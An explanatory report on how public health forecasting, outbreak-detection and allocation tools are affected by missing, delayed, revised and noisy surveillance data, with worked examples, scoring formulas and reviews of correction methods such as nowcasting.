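# How AI tools for public health decisions perform when their input data are wrong

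## What do AI public health tools decide, and how do their data go wrong?

Public health agencies use counts of positive laboratory tests, hospital admissions, deaths and packs of medicine dispensed to estimate where a disease is heading, look for outbreaks and divide scarce supplies. Computer tools now do part of this work. Some use machine learning, in which a program fits its predictions to past examples, and others use older statistical methods. Both kinds depend on figures that clinics, laboratories and hospitals report, and those figures are often incomplete, late or wrong. *Data corruption* means any difference between the data a tool receives and what happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

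### Forecasters, outbreak detectors and allocation tools

A *forecaster* predicts future cases, admissions or deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes one for influenza, an ensemble that merges the forecasts of many separate models. The 2 December edition of CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 53 forecasts from 43 modelling groups. It predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 laboratory-confirmed flu admissions in the week ending 19 December, a nearly fourfold range less than three weeks ahead. A hospital manager might use such a forecast to plan beds and staff. The risk is *forecast error*, the gap between the prediction and the figure later reported.

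An *outbreak detector* raises a warning when recent counts or reports look abnormal. Health staff then decide whether to send investigators. The outcome to watch is *detection delay*, the time between the start of an outbreak and the first correct warning. New York City's health department runs a detector every day with SaTScan, a free program that searches for groups of reports too close together in space and time to be explained by chance. *Outbreak of Legionnaires' Disease Associated with Cooling Tower Systems in Central Harlem* (McGibbon, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to one warning. On Friday 25 July 2025, the program picked out eight patients living within a one-kilometre radius who had tested positive for *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia. Staff confirmed five of the eight as cases within hours and opened an investigation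 that day. By 28 July they had sampled 43 cooling-tower systems. The outbreak still reached 118 confirmed cases and seven deaths.

SaTScan is a statistical tool rather than a machine-learning one. The department's guide to it, *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024), derives the settings from statistical and public health principles instead of tuning them on past data, but the tool still needs good reports.

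An *allocation tool* divides limited resources among places or people. Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, and its National Medical Supplies Agency ships them to clinics and hospitals every quarter. Officials estimated that about 42% of facility requests went unfulfilled, while other facilities held stock they could not use. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, built a replacement for the spreadsheet that had guided the shipments. A machine-learning model predicts each facility's demand for each product. An optimisation program then divides the central stock to minimise expected *unmet need*, the total demand that facilities' stock on hand and new allocations do not cover. A surplus at one facility does not offset a shortfall at another. Planners can override the result.

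In the second quarter of 2023, the government tried the tool in five of 16 districts, chosen by a randomised schedule. Consumption of the allocated medicines in those districts was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the tool. The tool was used nationwide from the next quarter. The researchers measured consumption because they could not observe unmet need. The records cover people who received medicine and omit those whom clinics turned away.

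Nobody has a good count of how many agencies use tools like these. In *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026) screened 5,400 records for reports of AI in actual use, published between January 2020 and July 2025, and found eight. Seven concern chatbots, symptom checkers and software for sifting research papers; the eighth describes a British pilot that forecast demand for health services. The review covered only settings relevant to high-income countries, and it excluded outbreaks, along with local disease modelling and prediction. The New York detector and the Sierra Leone tool fall outside those limits, and the flu ensemble probably does too. The reviewers also suspect that small local teams use AI and never write it up. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how common forecasters and detectors are, and better evidence that agencies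 seldom publish evaluations of AI in their other work. Most of the eight reports did not test effectiveness robustly.

### From an infection to a number in a database

In July 2026 American officials were investigating a multistate *Salmonella* outbreak from shell eggs. CDC's *When People Got Sick* (2026) counted 98 infected people. The true number was probably much higher, because many people recover without seeing a doctor or getting tested, and their infections never enter the data.

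CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* describes what happens if this patient does see a doctor. The doctor diagnoses the disease or a laboratory confirms it, and the doctor, laboratory or hospital reports the case to the local or state health department. The department uses the report to look for outbreaks and make sure the patient gets treatment. It also voluntarily sends CDC a copy without the patient's identity. CDC publishes provisional national counts for most such diseases every week. According to CDC's *About Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions Data*, health authorities use these data to follow trends, find high-risk areas and allocate resources.

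CDC's *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline* calls the whole interval between a person falling ill and officials reporting the case as part of an outbreak the "reporting lag". For the egg outbreak, it was usually three to four weeks. *Reporting delay* is the more general term for the time between any event, such as a clinic visit, and its appearance in the data. A long reporting delay usually lengthens the detection delay, which is the wait for a warning, but the two are not the same.

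Records can also arrive incomplete or wrong. American case notifications have a field for the kind of provider or facility that reported the case. In 2023, fewer than half of notifications had anything in that field, and over 85% of the entries were either "Laboratory" or "Unknown", according to the *DSWG Reporting Source Summary* (2025) from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE). Levin-Rector and colleagues list more troublesome defects from New York: laboratories that send the wrong home address, events that arrive twice, implausible dates of onset, and data feeds that stop. A wrong label can remove a case entirely. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* tested the program on a known outbreak with three linked cases, one of which the surveillance system had classed as out-of-state. The scan still found the cluster from the other two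 cases, but it might have missed it if another case had been lost.

Gaps in the data also matter after a warning. In Harlem, investigators worked from the city's registry of cooling towers, which listed 42 systems in the zone. They found a 43rd, unregistered tower only because staff happened to know of a new building nearby. It was one of the two towers whose bacteria closely matched the patients' samples.

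### A model of the reported count

One rough equation covers most of these troubles. Take the number of cases in place *i* and week *t*, as it stands in the database in a later week *s*:

**reported count (*i*, *t*, *s*) ≈ true cases (*i*, *t*) × reporting share (*i*, *t*) × fraction arrived (*i*, *s* − *t*) + errors (*i*, *t*, *s*)**

The *reporting share* is the fraction of true cases that are ever reported. The *fraction arrived* is the fraction of those reports that have reached the database after *s* − *t* weeks; it starts low and rises towards one. Errors can add or remove cases.

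Suppose a district has 1,000 infections in a week, 20% of them are eventually reported, and 30% of those reports arrive by the end of the week. Five duplicate records are also counted, so the first published count is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 5, or 65. Some weeks later, when all the reports are in and a clerk has deleted the duplicates, the count for the same week is 200, although the number of infections hasn't changed.

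| Fault | What happens | Part of the model it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | A source that should have sent data sends none, or leaves fields blank | Reporting share, or fraction arrived if the data come later |
| Reporting delay | Reports arrive days or weeks after the event | Fraction arrived |
| Revision (backfill) | An agency changes a figure it has already published | Fraction arrived, and errors as staff correct them |
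| Random noise | Chance scatter pushes counts up or down with no preferred direction | Errors |
| Under-reporting | Infected people never get a test, or nobody reports the result | Reporting share |
| Processing errors | Duplicates, wrong addresses, wrong codes, zeros that stand for "no entry" | Errors, or reporting share if the system drops the record |
| Strategic misreporting | Someone reports falsely because they gain from it | Reporting share or errors |
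| Tampering | Someone alters data without authority, in transit or in the database | Any term |

Missing records and under-reporting enter the equation in the same way, but an agency can often detect missing records. CDC knows which hospitals have failed to report. On 2 December 2026, it stated on its flu page that fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week in 33 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole, and warned that this could affect the validity of the forecasts. There is no comparable list of cases missed through under-reporting, such as people who stayed at home with a fever.

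Estimating the share of cases that are reported therefore takes evidence from outside the reports. Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread, is an example. Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* that American health departments reported 62,551 cases in 2022. That is about 13% of the estimated 476,000 diagnoses a year. The percentage is approximate because the number of diagnoses is itself an estimate and some positive tests reflect old infections.

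The number of reported cases isn't enough to determine the number of infections, because it also depends on the share of infections that are reported. A hundred reported cases could mean 1,000 infections if 10% are reported, or 200 if 50% are. More computing power can't determine which is correct without further information.

### Which faults do the most damage?

The size of a data fault is often a poor guide to its harm. Suppose two districts have 1,000 true cases each and share 100 courses of a drug in proportion to reported cases. If both report half their cases, each reports 500 and correctly gets 50 courses. If one reports 80% and the other 20%, the total is still 1,000 reported cases, but one district gets 80 courses and the other gets 20. *Uniform* corruption, which shrinks every count by the same proportion, distorts estimates of how much disease there is but preserves comparisons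 between places and weeks, while *uneven* corruption distorts the comparisons too.

Reporting is uneven in practice. Lescano, Larasati and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical analyses in disease surveillance systems*, examined an early-warning network in hospitals in Asia and Peru between 2000 and 2006. Indonesian sites sent data on 91% to 100% of days, and Peruvian sites on 69% to 100%. Visits to Peruvian sites in this network and in a military one showed that they had recorded between 66% and 90% of eligible patients. These figures are old and come from systems that were then new, but reporting is still uneven. Chung and colleagues note that missing data in Sierra Leone come disproportionately from poorer areas, where clinics are short of staff. Delays also vary by place. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, plotted how reports of flu-like illness in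 several Latin American countries approached their final values, and some countries' figures settled much faster than others. A ranking of such countries by their latest week of data would therefore partly reflect how quickly each one reports.

Reporting delays also make data uneven, because counts for recent weeks are less complete than those for older weeks. If true cases hold steady but only 40% of the newest week's reports have arrived, the chart shows a steep fall that never happened. If cases double that week but only half the reports have arrived, the chart looks flat.

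The direction of errors also matters. *Random* errors partly cancel when an analyst adds up many clinics or weeks, but *systematic* errors, which lean in one direction, do not, and collecting more data of the same kind only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Strategic misreporting is systematic, since people who gain from a false figure have reason to err the same way each time. Whether errors are systematic is separate from whether they differ between places. Small clinics may have noisier counts than large ones without being biased, and every clinic in a country may under-report by exactly half.

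Errors can enter a tool's *training data*, the past records used to build it, or its *live data*, the records that arrive when it is in use. When a clinic in Sierra Leone runs out of a medicine, it records low consumption however many patients ask for it. A model fitted to those months would predict low demand at the clinics that had run short. Chung and colleagues drop the months with stock-outs, but the remaining months may not be typical of the clinics that run out most. They also drop records in which the stock balance does not add up and those in which every entry is zero, probably a default value.

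New York's detector isn't trained as a machine-learning model is, but it compares recent reports with a baseline period, so faults in the baseline can cause a similar problem. An old outbreak left in the baseline makes a new one in the same neighbourhood harder to detect, even if every live report arrives on time. If a laboratory stops sending results, the live data are incomplete, and correcting the baseline won't help.

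A fault in the data may have little effect on a model's forecasts if it is the same in the training data and the data the model later receives. If hospitals have always reported 90% of flu admissions, a model fitted to their reports can predict next month's *reported* admissions well, but its forecasts will be wrong if hospitals start reporting only 70%.

### When the disease, or the way of counting it, has changed

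A jump in reported cases may reflect a change in the reporting rules rather than a real increase in disease. Reported Lyme disease in the United States rose 68.5% in 2022 over the yearly average for 2017–2019. Kugeler and colleagues attribute this mainly to a new case definition, which let states where Lyme disease is common report cases on laboratory evidence alone, without getting clinical details from doctors. Massachusetts, which had earlier changed its practice to save work, went from an average of 144 cases a year to 5,052, while Pennsylvania's count fell by 19%. If a national prevention budget had been divided in proportion to reported cases, Pennsylvania's share would have dropped from about 28% to 13%, with no evidence that its residents were any safer.

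The type of date recorded also changed. Most of the older records gave the date when the patient fell ill, but fewer than 5% of the 2022 records did. The laboratory and reporting dates used instead peaked two weeks later in the summer, so a forecasting model fitted to the old dates would predict the peak too early.

Nova Scotia made a similar change in 2023. *Changing case definition* (Nsitem, Cram and colleagues, 2026) applied both definitions to earlier years and found 1,745 confirmed cases from 2018 to 2022 under the old definition and 4,238 under the new one. Counts rose clearly under the new definition but fluctuated without a trend under the old one. One likely reason is that the old definition needed clinical information, and public health follow-up of positive tests fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and never fully recovered. In the equation, the reporting share shrank while laboratory-confirmed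 infections grew, so the product stayed roughly level.

The new series is not necessarily accurate, and it remains unclear how much of the rise is disease and how much is testing. Laboratories adopted a more sensitive test in April 2021, and the number of tests rose along with the number of cases. A real increase is plausible, because the upward trend remained after a correction for the new test and warmer weather gives ticks a longer season. The laboratory-only count also omits people with the early rash, for whom doctors do not recommend a blood test.

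Policy can make it even harder to tell a change in infections from a change in which infections are counted. Memon and colleagues model surveillance data as depending on both the hidden state of the epidemic and the authorities' last action, because a testing campaign changes both how many infections occur and which ones are counted.

The opposite mistake is to blame the data when the world has changed. Harrison and colleagues describe a British pilot that used machine learning to forecast, up to 28 days ahead, when demand for young children's care would peak in the winter of 2022–23. It correctly predicted the peak in emergency visits for acute bronchiolitis, but missed the peak in calls about coughs to the NHS 111 telephone line until more data had come in. The records were not at fault. The forecast failed because the volume of calls was unprecedented.

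Levin-Rector and colleagues warn that SaTScan may flag either a true cluster or a data error, and they advise staff to inspect the patient list before acting. In Harlem, this kind of checking continued throughout the outbreak. Of the 129 reports the department received, 118 were confirmed cases.

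## What happens to forecasts when official figures are revised or stop arriving?

Forecasters have to extrapolate from an agency's provisional figures, before all the late reports and corrections have come in. The newest weeks usually matter most to the forecast, but their data are incomplete. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) carries a standing notice that all its data are preliminary.

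### How far first figures are from final ones

*Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021) gives the example of a figure first published as 223. It rose to 236 a week later, stayed there the next week, then jumped to 404 and did not change again. Anyone who saw 236 two weeks in a row could reasonably have taken it for the final count.

*Backfill error* measures how wrong a provisional figure is:

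**backfill error = |provisional figure − final figure| ÷ final figure**

For the third value in the example, this is |236 − 404| ÷ 404, or 41.6%. *Stability time* is the number of weeks a figure takes to come within a chosen distance of its final value and stay there. Kamarthi and colleagues use a 5% threshold, which gives a stability time of four here because the fourth published value is the first within 5% of 404.

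Researchers saved weekly copies of 21 COVID-19 data series for all 50 US states, starting in April 2020. The series included deaths, hospital admissions, test results, phone-based measures of people's movements and a symptom survey on Facebook. The figures for June to December 2020 yielded more than 30,000 revision sequences. In the median series, the first published values had an average backfill error (the difference from the settled value) of 32%. Death counts, which the forecasters were trying to predict, were far more reliable, with an average error of about 5%. They took roughly three weeks to settle, and the other series took roughly four.

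Backfill error averaged 1.6% for the five least-revised series and 1,743% for the five most-revised. An undercount can't produce an error above 100%, so errors that large must come from first values far above the final ones, or from final values close to zero. Even the national death count had a backfill error of 48% for the first week of June 2020.

These numbers come from the first year of a pandemic, and routine systems may be steadier. Reporting delays also differ by disease. According to *Nowcast-It*, a paper on software for correcting late data, they range from several days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS.

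### Why larger revisions did not always mean worse forecasts

Forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths did not always do worse where the figures were revised more. Kamarthi and colleagues studied five of the most accurate forecasters: two mechanistic models, which simulate how an infection spreads, two statistical models, and the official ensemble. They calculated each one's *mean absolute error*, the average size of the miss, against both the first published deaths and the final deaths. As revisions got larger, the gap between the two scores could rise or fall, depending on the model and the data series. One mechanistic model, YYG, did better where revisions were larger. The researchers suggest that COVID-19 revisions were more complex than those for seasonal flu.

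Arithmetic may explain part of the result. Suppose a model forecasts 110 deaths, the first count is 95 and the final count is 108. The revision reduces the model's error from 15 to 2. If the model had forecast 96, the same revision would have raised its error from 1 to 12. The effect of a revision depends on whether it brings the figure closer to the forecast or further from it, which backfill error doesn't measure.

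On average, revisions moved the official death counts further from the models' forecasts. The models' mean absolute error was 9.6 deaths smaller when measured against first-published counts than against final ones, so anyone who scored them promptly would have overrated them. A model trained on provisional counts learns to predict provisional counts, so an official who picks the forecaster with the best recent scores may be choosing the one that best predicts incomplete data.

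### How Back2Future corrects another model's forecast

Kamarthi and colleagues' remedy, also called Back2Future, is a neural network that adjusts the output of an existing forecaster. It needs that forecaster's past predictions and an archive of how the data changed after publication. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the revision histories of all 1,050 series (21 for each of 50 states) and links those with similar patterns. It might link hospital admissions in one state to test counts in another if both tend to start low and jump in the third week.
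2. It goes through each history in order and learns to predict the next revised value, using the linked series as well. For the current week, which has only first figures, it projects the coming revisions.
3. It processes the forecaster's track record: what the model predicted, what the agency first published and what the figure later became.
4. It combines these results into a correction, γ, between −1 and 1, and multiplies the original forecast by 1 + γ. If the forecast is 200 deaths and γ is 0.08, the corrected forecast is 216.

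The researchers designed the method on data from 2020 and tested it on forecasts for January to June 2021, retraining it every week on only the data available by then. They report that it improved leading models by 6.65% to 11.24%. The official ensemble, which was already the best forecaster, improved by less, 3.6% to 5.18%. Gains were also smaller for forecasts further ahead. For CMU-TS, one of the statistical models, the error fell by 7.5% for forecasts two weeks ahead and 5.7% for those four weeks ahead.

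The method seems to need both the revision histories and the forecaster's track record. It made all five models worse without the revision histories, and cut the mean absolute error by at most 2.4% without the track record. The full method's performance levelled off after only about six weeks of revision data.

A gain of around 7% is useful but modest. The test covered deaths, whose first figures were unusually accurate, so it is hard to say how much the method would help with a target that agencies revise by 30%. The paper's most striking result is from the anomalous week of June 2020, when Back2Future moved the ensemble's predictions up to 74.2% closer to the final count. That result is weaker evidence because the week fell inside the period the researchers used to tune the method's settings.

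### Nowcasting from partial reports

A more direct approach is to correct the data before forecasting from them. A *nowcast* estimates the current or very recent count from the reports that have arrived so far. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version adapted from a technique used in insurance, where claims also arrive late.

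The method starts from a table of case counts with a row for each date and a column for each length of delay. Older rows are complete, so they show what share of cases usually arrives on the first day, the second day and so on. If four cases have arrived for today and 40% usually arrive on the first day, the nowcast of today's final count is 4 ÷ 0.40, or 10. The program then makes nowcasts for past dates, compares them with the counts that eventually came in, and uses the errors to set the width of its uncertainty range.

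The division magnifies chance variation as well as real changes. One extra report today would raise the nowcast from 10 to 12.5. The method also assumes that delays remain roughly the same. If a holiday has cut the share that arrives on the first day to 20%, the true count behind those four reports is 20, twice the nowcast.

Even so, the simple method beat unadjusted data in every case study. On German COVID-19 hospital admissions from the winter of 2021–22, its 95% ranges contained the later count 96% of the time. Johnson and colleagues scored the nowcasts with the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which penalises wide ranges and observations that fall outside them, so lower is better. Treating each weekday separately improved the score by 7%. Using the national delay pattern for children under five made the score for that group more than twice as bad, probably because reports about young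 children arrived faster than average and the national pattern therefore inflated their counts. The team also found a bug in the older German program on which they had based their method, and their bug-free version scored 12% better nationally.

In England in the winter of 2023–24, about 20% of each week's norovirus cases entered the data after the week had ended. *An application of nowcasting methods* shows that the uncorrected data made cases appear to tail off when they had not. Johnson and colleagues' basic method performed better on these data than repeating the previous week's counts, but a more elaborate statistical model performed better still.

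Many public health measures are fractions, such as the share of tests that are positive, and these are harder to correct because the numerator and denominator arrive at different speeds. Suppose 30 of the first 100 insurance claims for a day concern COVID-19, and the eventual total is 60 out of 400. The share falls from 30% to 15% although both counts rose. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-RF, a tool that handles both counts and fractions. It predicts the later value from the latest weekly average, the day of the week, the time of the month and the size of other recent revisions.

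| COVID-19 data | Typical error of the earliest figure | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in Massachusetts | Off by a factor of about 13 | 13–16% |
| Share of insurance claims that concern COVID-19 | 57% | 15–17% |
| Share of antigen tests that are positive | 14% | 6–7% |

The errors in the table are approximate because Tang and colleagues calculated them from scores on a logarithmic scale. Their paper gives the Massachusetts error as 1,189% because of that scale, but if the first count is a thirteenth of the later one, the ordinary backfill error is about 92%.

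Delphi-RF also trains faster than Epinowcast, an established tool of similar accuracy. For the insurance counts, it took about 24 seconds to train for one state, while Epinowcast took roughly 40 minutes. An agency covering 50 states and several data series could run Delphi-RF every day.

Like the simple method, Delphi-RF is vulnerable because it learns from past revisions. Its accuracy fell during the Omicron wave of late 2021 and early 2022, when cases surged and reporting patterns changed abruptly. Memon and colleagues cite earlier findings that reporting delays harm forecasts most near turning points. If so, nowcasts may be least reliable when forecasters most need them. Tang and colleagues propose an alarm that would warn users when revisions become unusual, but they have not built one. They also did not test whether using their corrected figures improves forecasts.

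The Massachusetts health department, the Dutch public health institute, the UK Health Security Agency, Germany's Robert Koch Institute and CDC regularly use nowcasting, but Johnson and colleagues call these uses exceptions. Most surveillance systems that could use a nowcast still publish uncorrected figures or leave out data from the most recent days.

### Testing a tool on data as first seen

Revision also makes it easy to test a forecasting model unfairly on old data. If a tester downloads the final figures for 2022 and asks a model to "forecast" March from February, the model receives a complete February, which no real forecaster had at the time. A fair test uses the *data as first seen*, the version available on the day the forecast was due, and grades the forecast against a later version.

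Researchers still publish results without testing their methods on preliminary data. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) tests ConvRt, a method for estimating how many people each infected person infects, on finalised counts, and acknowledges that it may do worse with preliminary data. Using finalised counts is reasonable for a first test of a statistical method, but it doesn't show how ConvRt would perform in a health department.

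If a tester grades every forecast against today's database, the figures used for older forecasts will have had longer to change. Johnson and colleagues avoid this by grading each German nowcast against the data as they stood 40 days later. Tang and colleagues wait 14 days for the Massachusetts cases, 45 for antigen tests and 60 for insurance claims. A longer wait gives more accurate figures, but the newest example the model can learn from is then up to two months old. In some states the claims for a single day took more than 180 days to settle, so a model trained only on settled figures would be learning from the previous wave of the epidemic.

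An agency that overwrites its database each week without keeping the old versions destroys the evidence needed to test a forecaster fairly and the revision histories used to train Back2Future and Delphi-RF.

### When the figures stop arriving

In October and November 2025, a US federal government shutdown interrupted many official health data feeds. Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season* noted that CDC's last weekly flu report covered the week ending 20 September. The Sick Times normally tracks four national COVID-19 measures, but its *National COVID-19 trends, October 21* (2025) had new data for only one, the level of virus in sewage, based on data from the WastewaterSCAN monitoring project.

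States and counties kept collecting reports, but CDC stopped combining them into a national picture. In *CDC data interrupted, so we went state by state*, the Johns Hopkins researcher Caitlin Rivers describes visiting all 50 state health department websites to piece one together. Some states also had gaps in their own data. Georgia paused its flu report because it lacked CDC data, according to The Sick Times' *Shutdown leaves gaps in states' health data, possibly endangering lives* (2025). Some Georgia hospitals report to the state and others directly to CDC, so the state did not have data on all its cases.

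When official reports stop arriving, models have to forecast further ahead from the last data they received. On 18 October, the newest national flu report was four weeks old, so a model that relied on it would have had to look five weeks ahead to predict the following week. Nowcasting can't fill such a gap, because it scales up the reports that have arrived, and there were none. When reporting resumes and a backlog arrives all at once, the delays look much longer than normal, and a nowcasting tool that learns from those weeks may inflate later counts. Tang and colleagues' results don't cover this situation, since they removed long periods of disrupted reporting from their insurance and antigen data before testing.

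CDC data updates resumed unevenly after the shutdown. Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025) reported on 18 November that CDC had updated its flu pages but not its sewage data, which had not changed since before the shutdown. A government spokesperson called this a normal return to operations. By 10 December the flu forecasts were running, with 38 submissions from 30 groups. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) predicted between 5,400 and 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December, and warned that in 29 states fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported data for the latest week.

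The shutdown alone probably doesn't explain those missing hospitals. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) still listed 26 states below the same threshold two months later. CDC's forecast charts also omit admissions from 27 April to 31 October 2024, when the government had paused mandatory reporting.

Other feeds stopped with less notice. HealthDay's *Long pauses in CDC surveillance databases may compromise public health decision making* (2026) describes an audit by Jeremy Jacobs of Vanderbilt University and colleagues, which found that 38 of 82 CDC databases once updated at least monthly had stalled by 28 October 2025. NBC News' *Dozens of CDC databases aren't being updated* (2026) reported that 34 of the 38 had received no new entries for six months, so the government shutdown was not the main cause. Most of the stalled databases concerned vaccines, so the effect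 on forecasts of flu admissions was probably small.

It is unclear how much the shutdown reduced forecast accuracy, and published estimates are hard to find. The timing probably limited the loss, because national flu activity was still low in the week ending 25 October and there was less change to miss than in late December. A research team with archived data could measure the effect by running the same forecasters twice for each week of the shutdown, once with the figures available at the time and once with the figures that should have been available, and comparing both sets of forecasts with the final counts. Most measurements of lost accuracy come from experiments in which researchers deliberately delete, delay or distort data.

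## How much accuracy do forecasting models lose when data are missing, late or noisy?

An agency rarely knows how much accuracy it has lost to a data fault, because it has no undamaged copy of the data for comparison. In *fault injection*, a researcher damages a dataset by a known amount, reruns the model and compares the new errors with the old ones. If the typical miss rises from 50 cases to 60, the fault has increased the error by 20%. Repeating the test at several levels of damage gives a degradation curve.

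Ziarelli, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *A model learning framework for inferring the dynamics of transmission rate*, tested a model that learns how temperature affects the spread of a disease. They simulated epidemics, so they knew the true counts, and then altered each weekly count:

**noisy count = true count × (1 + *u* × *κ*)**

*κ* is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *u* sets the severity of the noise. At *u* = 0.1, noise changes a true count of 1,000 to a value between 900 and 1,100 about two-thirds of the time. The researchers tried six values of *u* from 0 to 0.1 and trained the model 20 times at each, because a neural network's results depend partly on its random starting values. Both the median error and the spread among the 20 runs rose with the noise. An agency that trains such a model only once on noisy data therefore runs a greater risk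 of getting one with a large error.

Ziarelli and colleagues compared the forecasts with the noise-free counts. Even a perfect forecaster would seem to get worse if tested against the noisy counts, because random noise is unpredictable.

Independent random errors are easy to add to data and may be among the easier faults for forecasting models to handle. *Reservoir* (2026), a large set of simulated epidemics for training and testing models, includes messier faults. In its simulations, counts drop at weekends, laboratory errors affect whole batches of about 100 cases, and delays shorten as an outbreak goes on. The share of infections that get reported can also rise during the outbreak, so reported cases grow faster than infections.

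### Scoring the damage

*Root mean squared error* (RMSE) is a common score for forecasts that consist of a single number:

**RMSE = √(average of (forecast − observed)²)**

RMSE squares each miss, which gives large misses extra weight. Three forecasts that each miss by 10 cases have an RMSE of 10. If two forecasts are perfect and the third misses by 30, the average miss is still 10, but the RMSE is 17.3.

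RMSE ignores the uncertainty range around a forecast. The WIS, which Johnson and colleagues used for their nowcasts, takes it into account. The calculation starts with a score for each interval:

**interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the observation outside the interval**

The share of observations that ought to fall outside is α, so an 80% interval has an α of 0.2. For a forecast with *K* intervals:

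**WIS = [½ × |observed − median| + sum of (α ÷ 2) × interval score] ÷ (*K* + ½)**

Suppose a forecast gives a median of 100 admissions and a single 80% interval of 80 to 120, and 130 patients arrive. The interval score is 40 + 10 × 10, or 140. The WIS is (½ × 30 + 0.1 × 140) ÷ 1.5, or 19.3. A wider interval of 60 to 140 would have had a better (lower) WIS of 15.3. If 105 patients had arrived, the narrower interval would have had the better WIS, 4.3 compared with 7.0.

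*Coverage*, a simpler check on the same thing, is the share of observations that fall inside the intervals. For a 90% interval, it should be about 90%.

### A disease model and a pattern-finder on the same damaged data

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, introduced gaps, delays and noise into the input data of two models. Their model, SL-BiLEM, divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. Equations describe how people move from one group to the next. The transmission rate depends on government restrictions, news coverage and the public's own caution. A small neural network learns the effect of caution from case counts, under the constraints that caution cannot fall as risk rises and cannot jump from one day to the next.

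The other model was a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a neural network that detects patterns in a series of past values and contains no disease equations. The table shows how much each model's RMSE rose from its value on undamaged data.

| Damage | SL-BiLEM | TCN |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of data missing | +2% | +12% |
| 20% of data missing | +4% | +28% |
| One-day delay | +9% | +15% |
| Two-day delay | +18% | +38% |
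| ±10% noise | +16% | +22% |
| ±20% noise | +33% | +51% |

SL-BiLEM lost less accuracy than the TCN in all six tests. The TCN's loss was seven times as large with 20% of the data missing, but only about one and a half times as large with ±20% noise. Doubling the severity of a fault roughly doubled SL-BiLEM's loss and more than doubled the TCN's, but two levels per fault are too few to show whether that pattern would continue.

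### Why transmission equations can help

Disease equations restrict how infections can change from one day to the next. Suppose infections are growing by 10% a day, and the counts are 100 on the first day, missing on the second and 121 on the third. A growth equation fills the gap with 110. A neural network without such an equation has to learn the relationship from examples, and a short outbreak provides few.

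Wang and colleagues attribute the small loss from missing data to two features of their model. They say its constraints on sudden changes in caution absorb delays, and they note that it allows for more scatter in the counts than pure chance would produce. These explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them by removing one feature at a time on damaged data. On undamaged data, removing the constraints raised the error by 33%.

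Equations probably help less against noise because a wrong count can distort the estimated size or growth rate of the epidemic. If the estimated growth rate is too high, the error compounds every day.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence in *EPI-SST* that structure is useful. Their neural network generates forecasts through a *renewal equation*, in which new infections depend on a weighted sum of recent infections multiplied by a reproduction number. When they replaced the equation with an unrestricted neural network, RMSE on COVID-19 hospital admissions rose by 31.6%. The standard deviation across five training runs also rose from 0.035 to 0.184, on an average error of 0.437. They injected no faults into the data, so the test supports the general idea but doesn't show how much the equation would help when reports are missing or late.

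### How far to trust the SL-BiLEM figures

The three datasets were small. One covered 14 days of the COVID-19 outbreak on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* in 2020, another covered 14 days of a flu outbreak at a British boarding school in 1978, and the third had 47 observations from Illinois schools in 2022. Wang and colleagues don't report which datasets they altered, how often they repeated the tests, or whether they measured errors against clean or noisy counts. Deleting 20% of a 14-day series removes about three days, and the result could depend heavily on which days were deleted.

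The smallest increases in RMSE, 2% and 4%, may be due to chance. Even on undamaged data, SL-BiLEM's RMSE varied between test periods by 15% to 22% of its average, depending on the dataset, although comparing the same periods before and after damage would remove some of this variation.

A model's error can also rise by only a small percentage and still leave a poor forecast, because the error was large to begin with. On the Illinois data, the RMSE with undamaged data was 7.12 cases for SL-BiLEM and 7.32 for the TCN. The schools recorded 383 cases over the 47 observations, or about eight per observation, so both models' errors were nearly as large as the average count. If losing 20% of the data had the reported effect there, the errors would rise to about 7.4 cases for SL-BiLEM and 9.4 for the TCN.

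Wang and colleagues compared eight models on undamaged data but only their own model, SL-BiLEM, and one other on damaged data. A simple disease model, in which transmission drops once cases pass a threshold, had beaten SL-BiLEM on the undamaged Illinois data with an RMSE of 6.93. Because they didn't test that simple model on damaged data, the experiment can't separate the benefit of SL-BiLEM from the benefit of having any disease equations at all.

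The injected faults were also milder than many real ones. A missing day leaves a visible gap in the data, but when a fifth of hospitals fail to report, the count is only lower, and a model may treat the drop as a real decline. A delay of one or two days is also short compared with the weeks many official figures take to become final.

Delays may do less harm when they affect only one of several inputs. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) forecast COVID-19 admissions in Virginia from past admissions and the level of virus in sewage. The sewage data improved forecasts, especially during surges, and remained useful when the researchers simulated delays in reporting them. The model could still use recent admissions, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had no second measure of infections.

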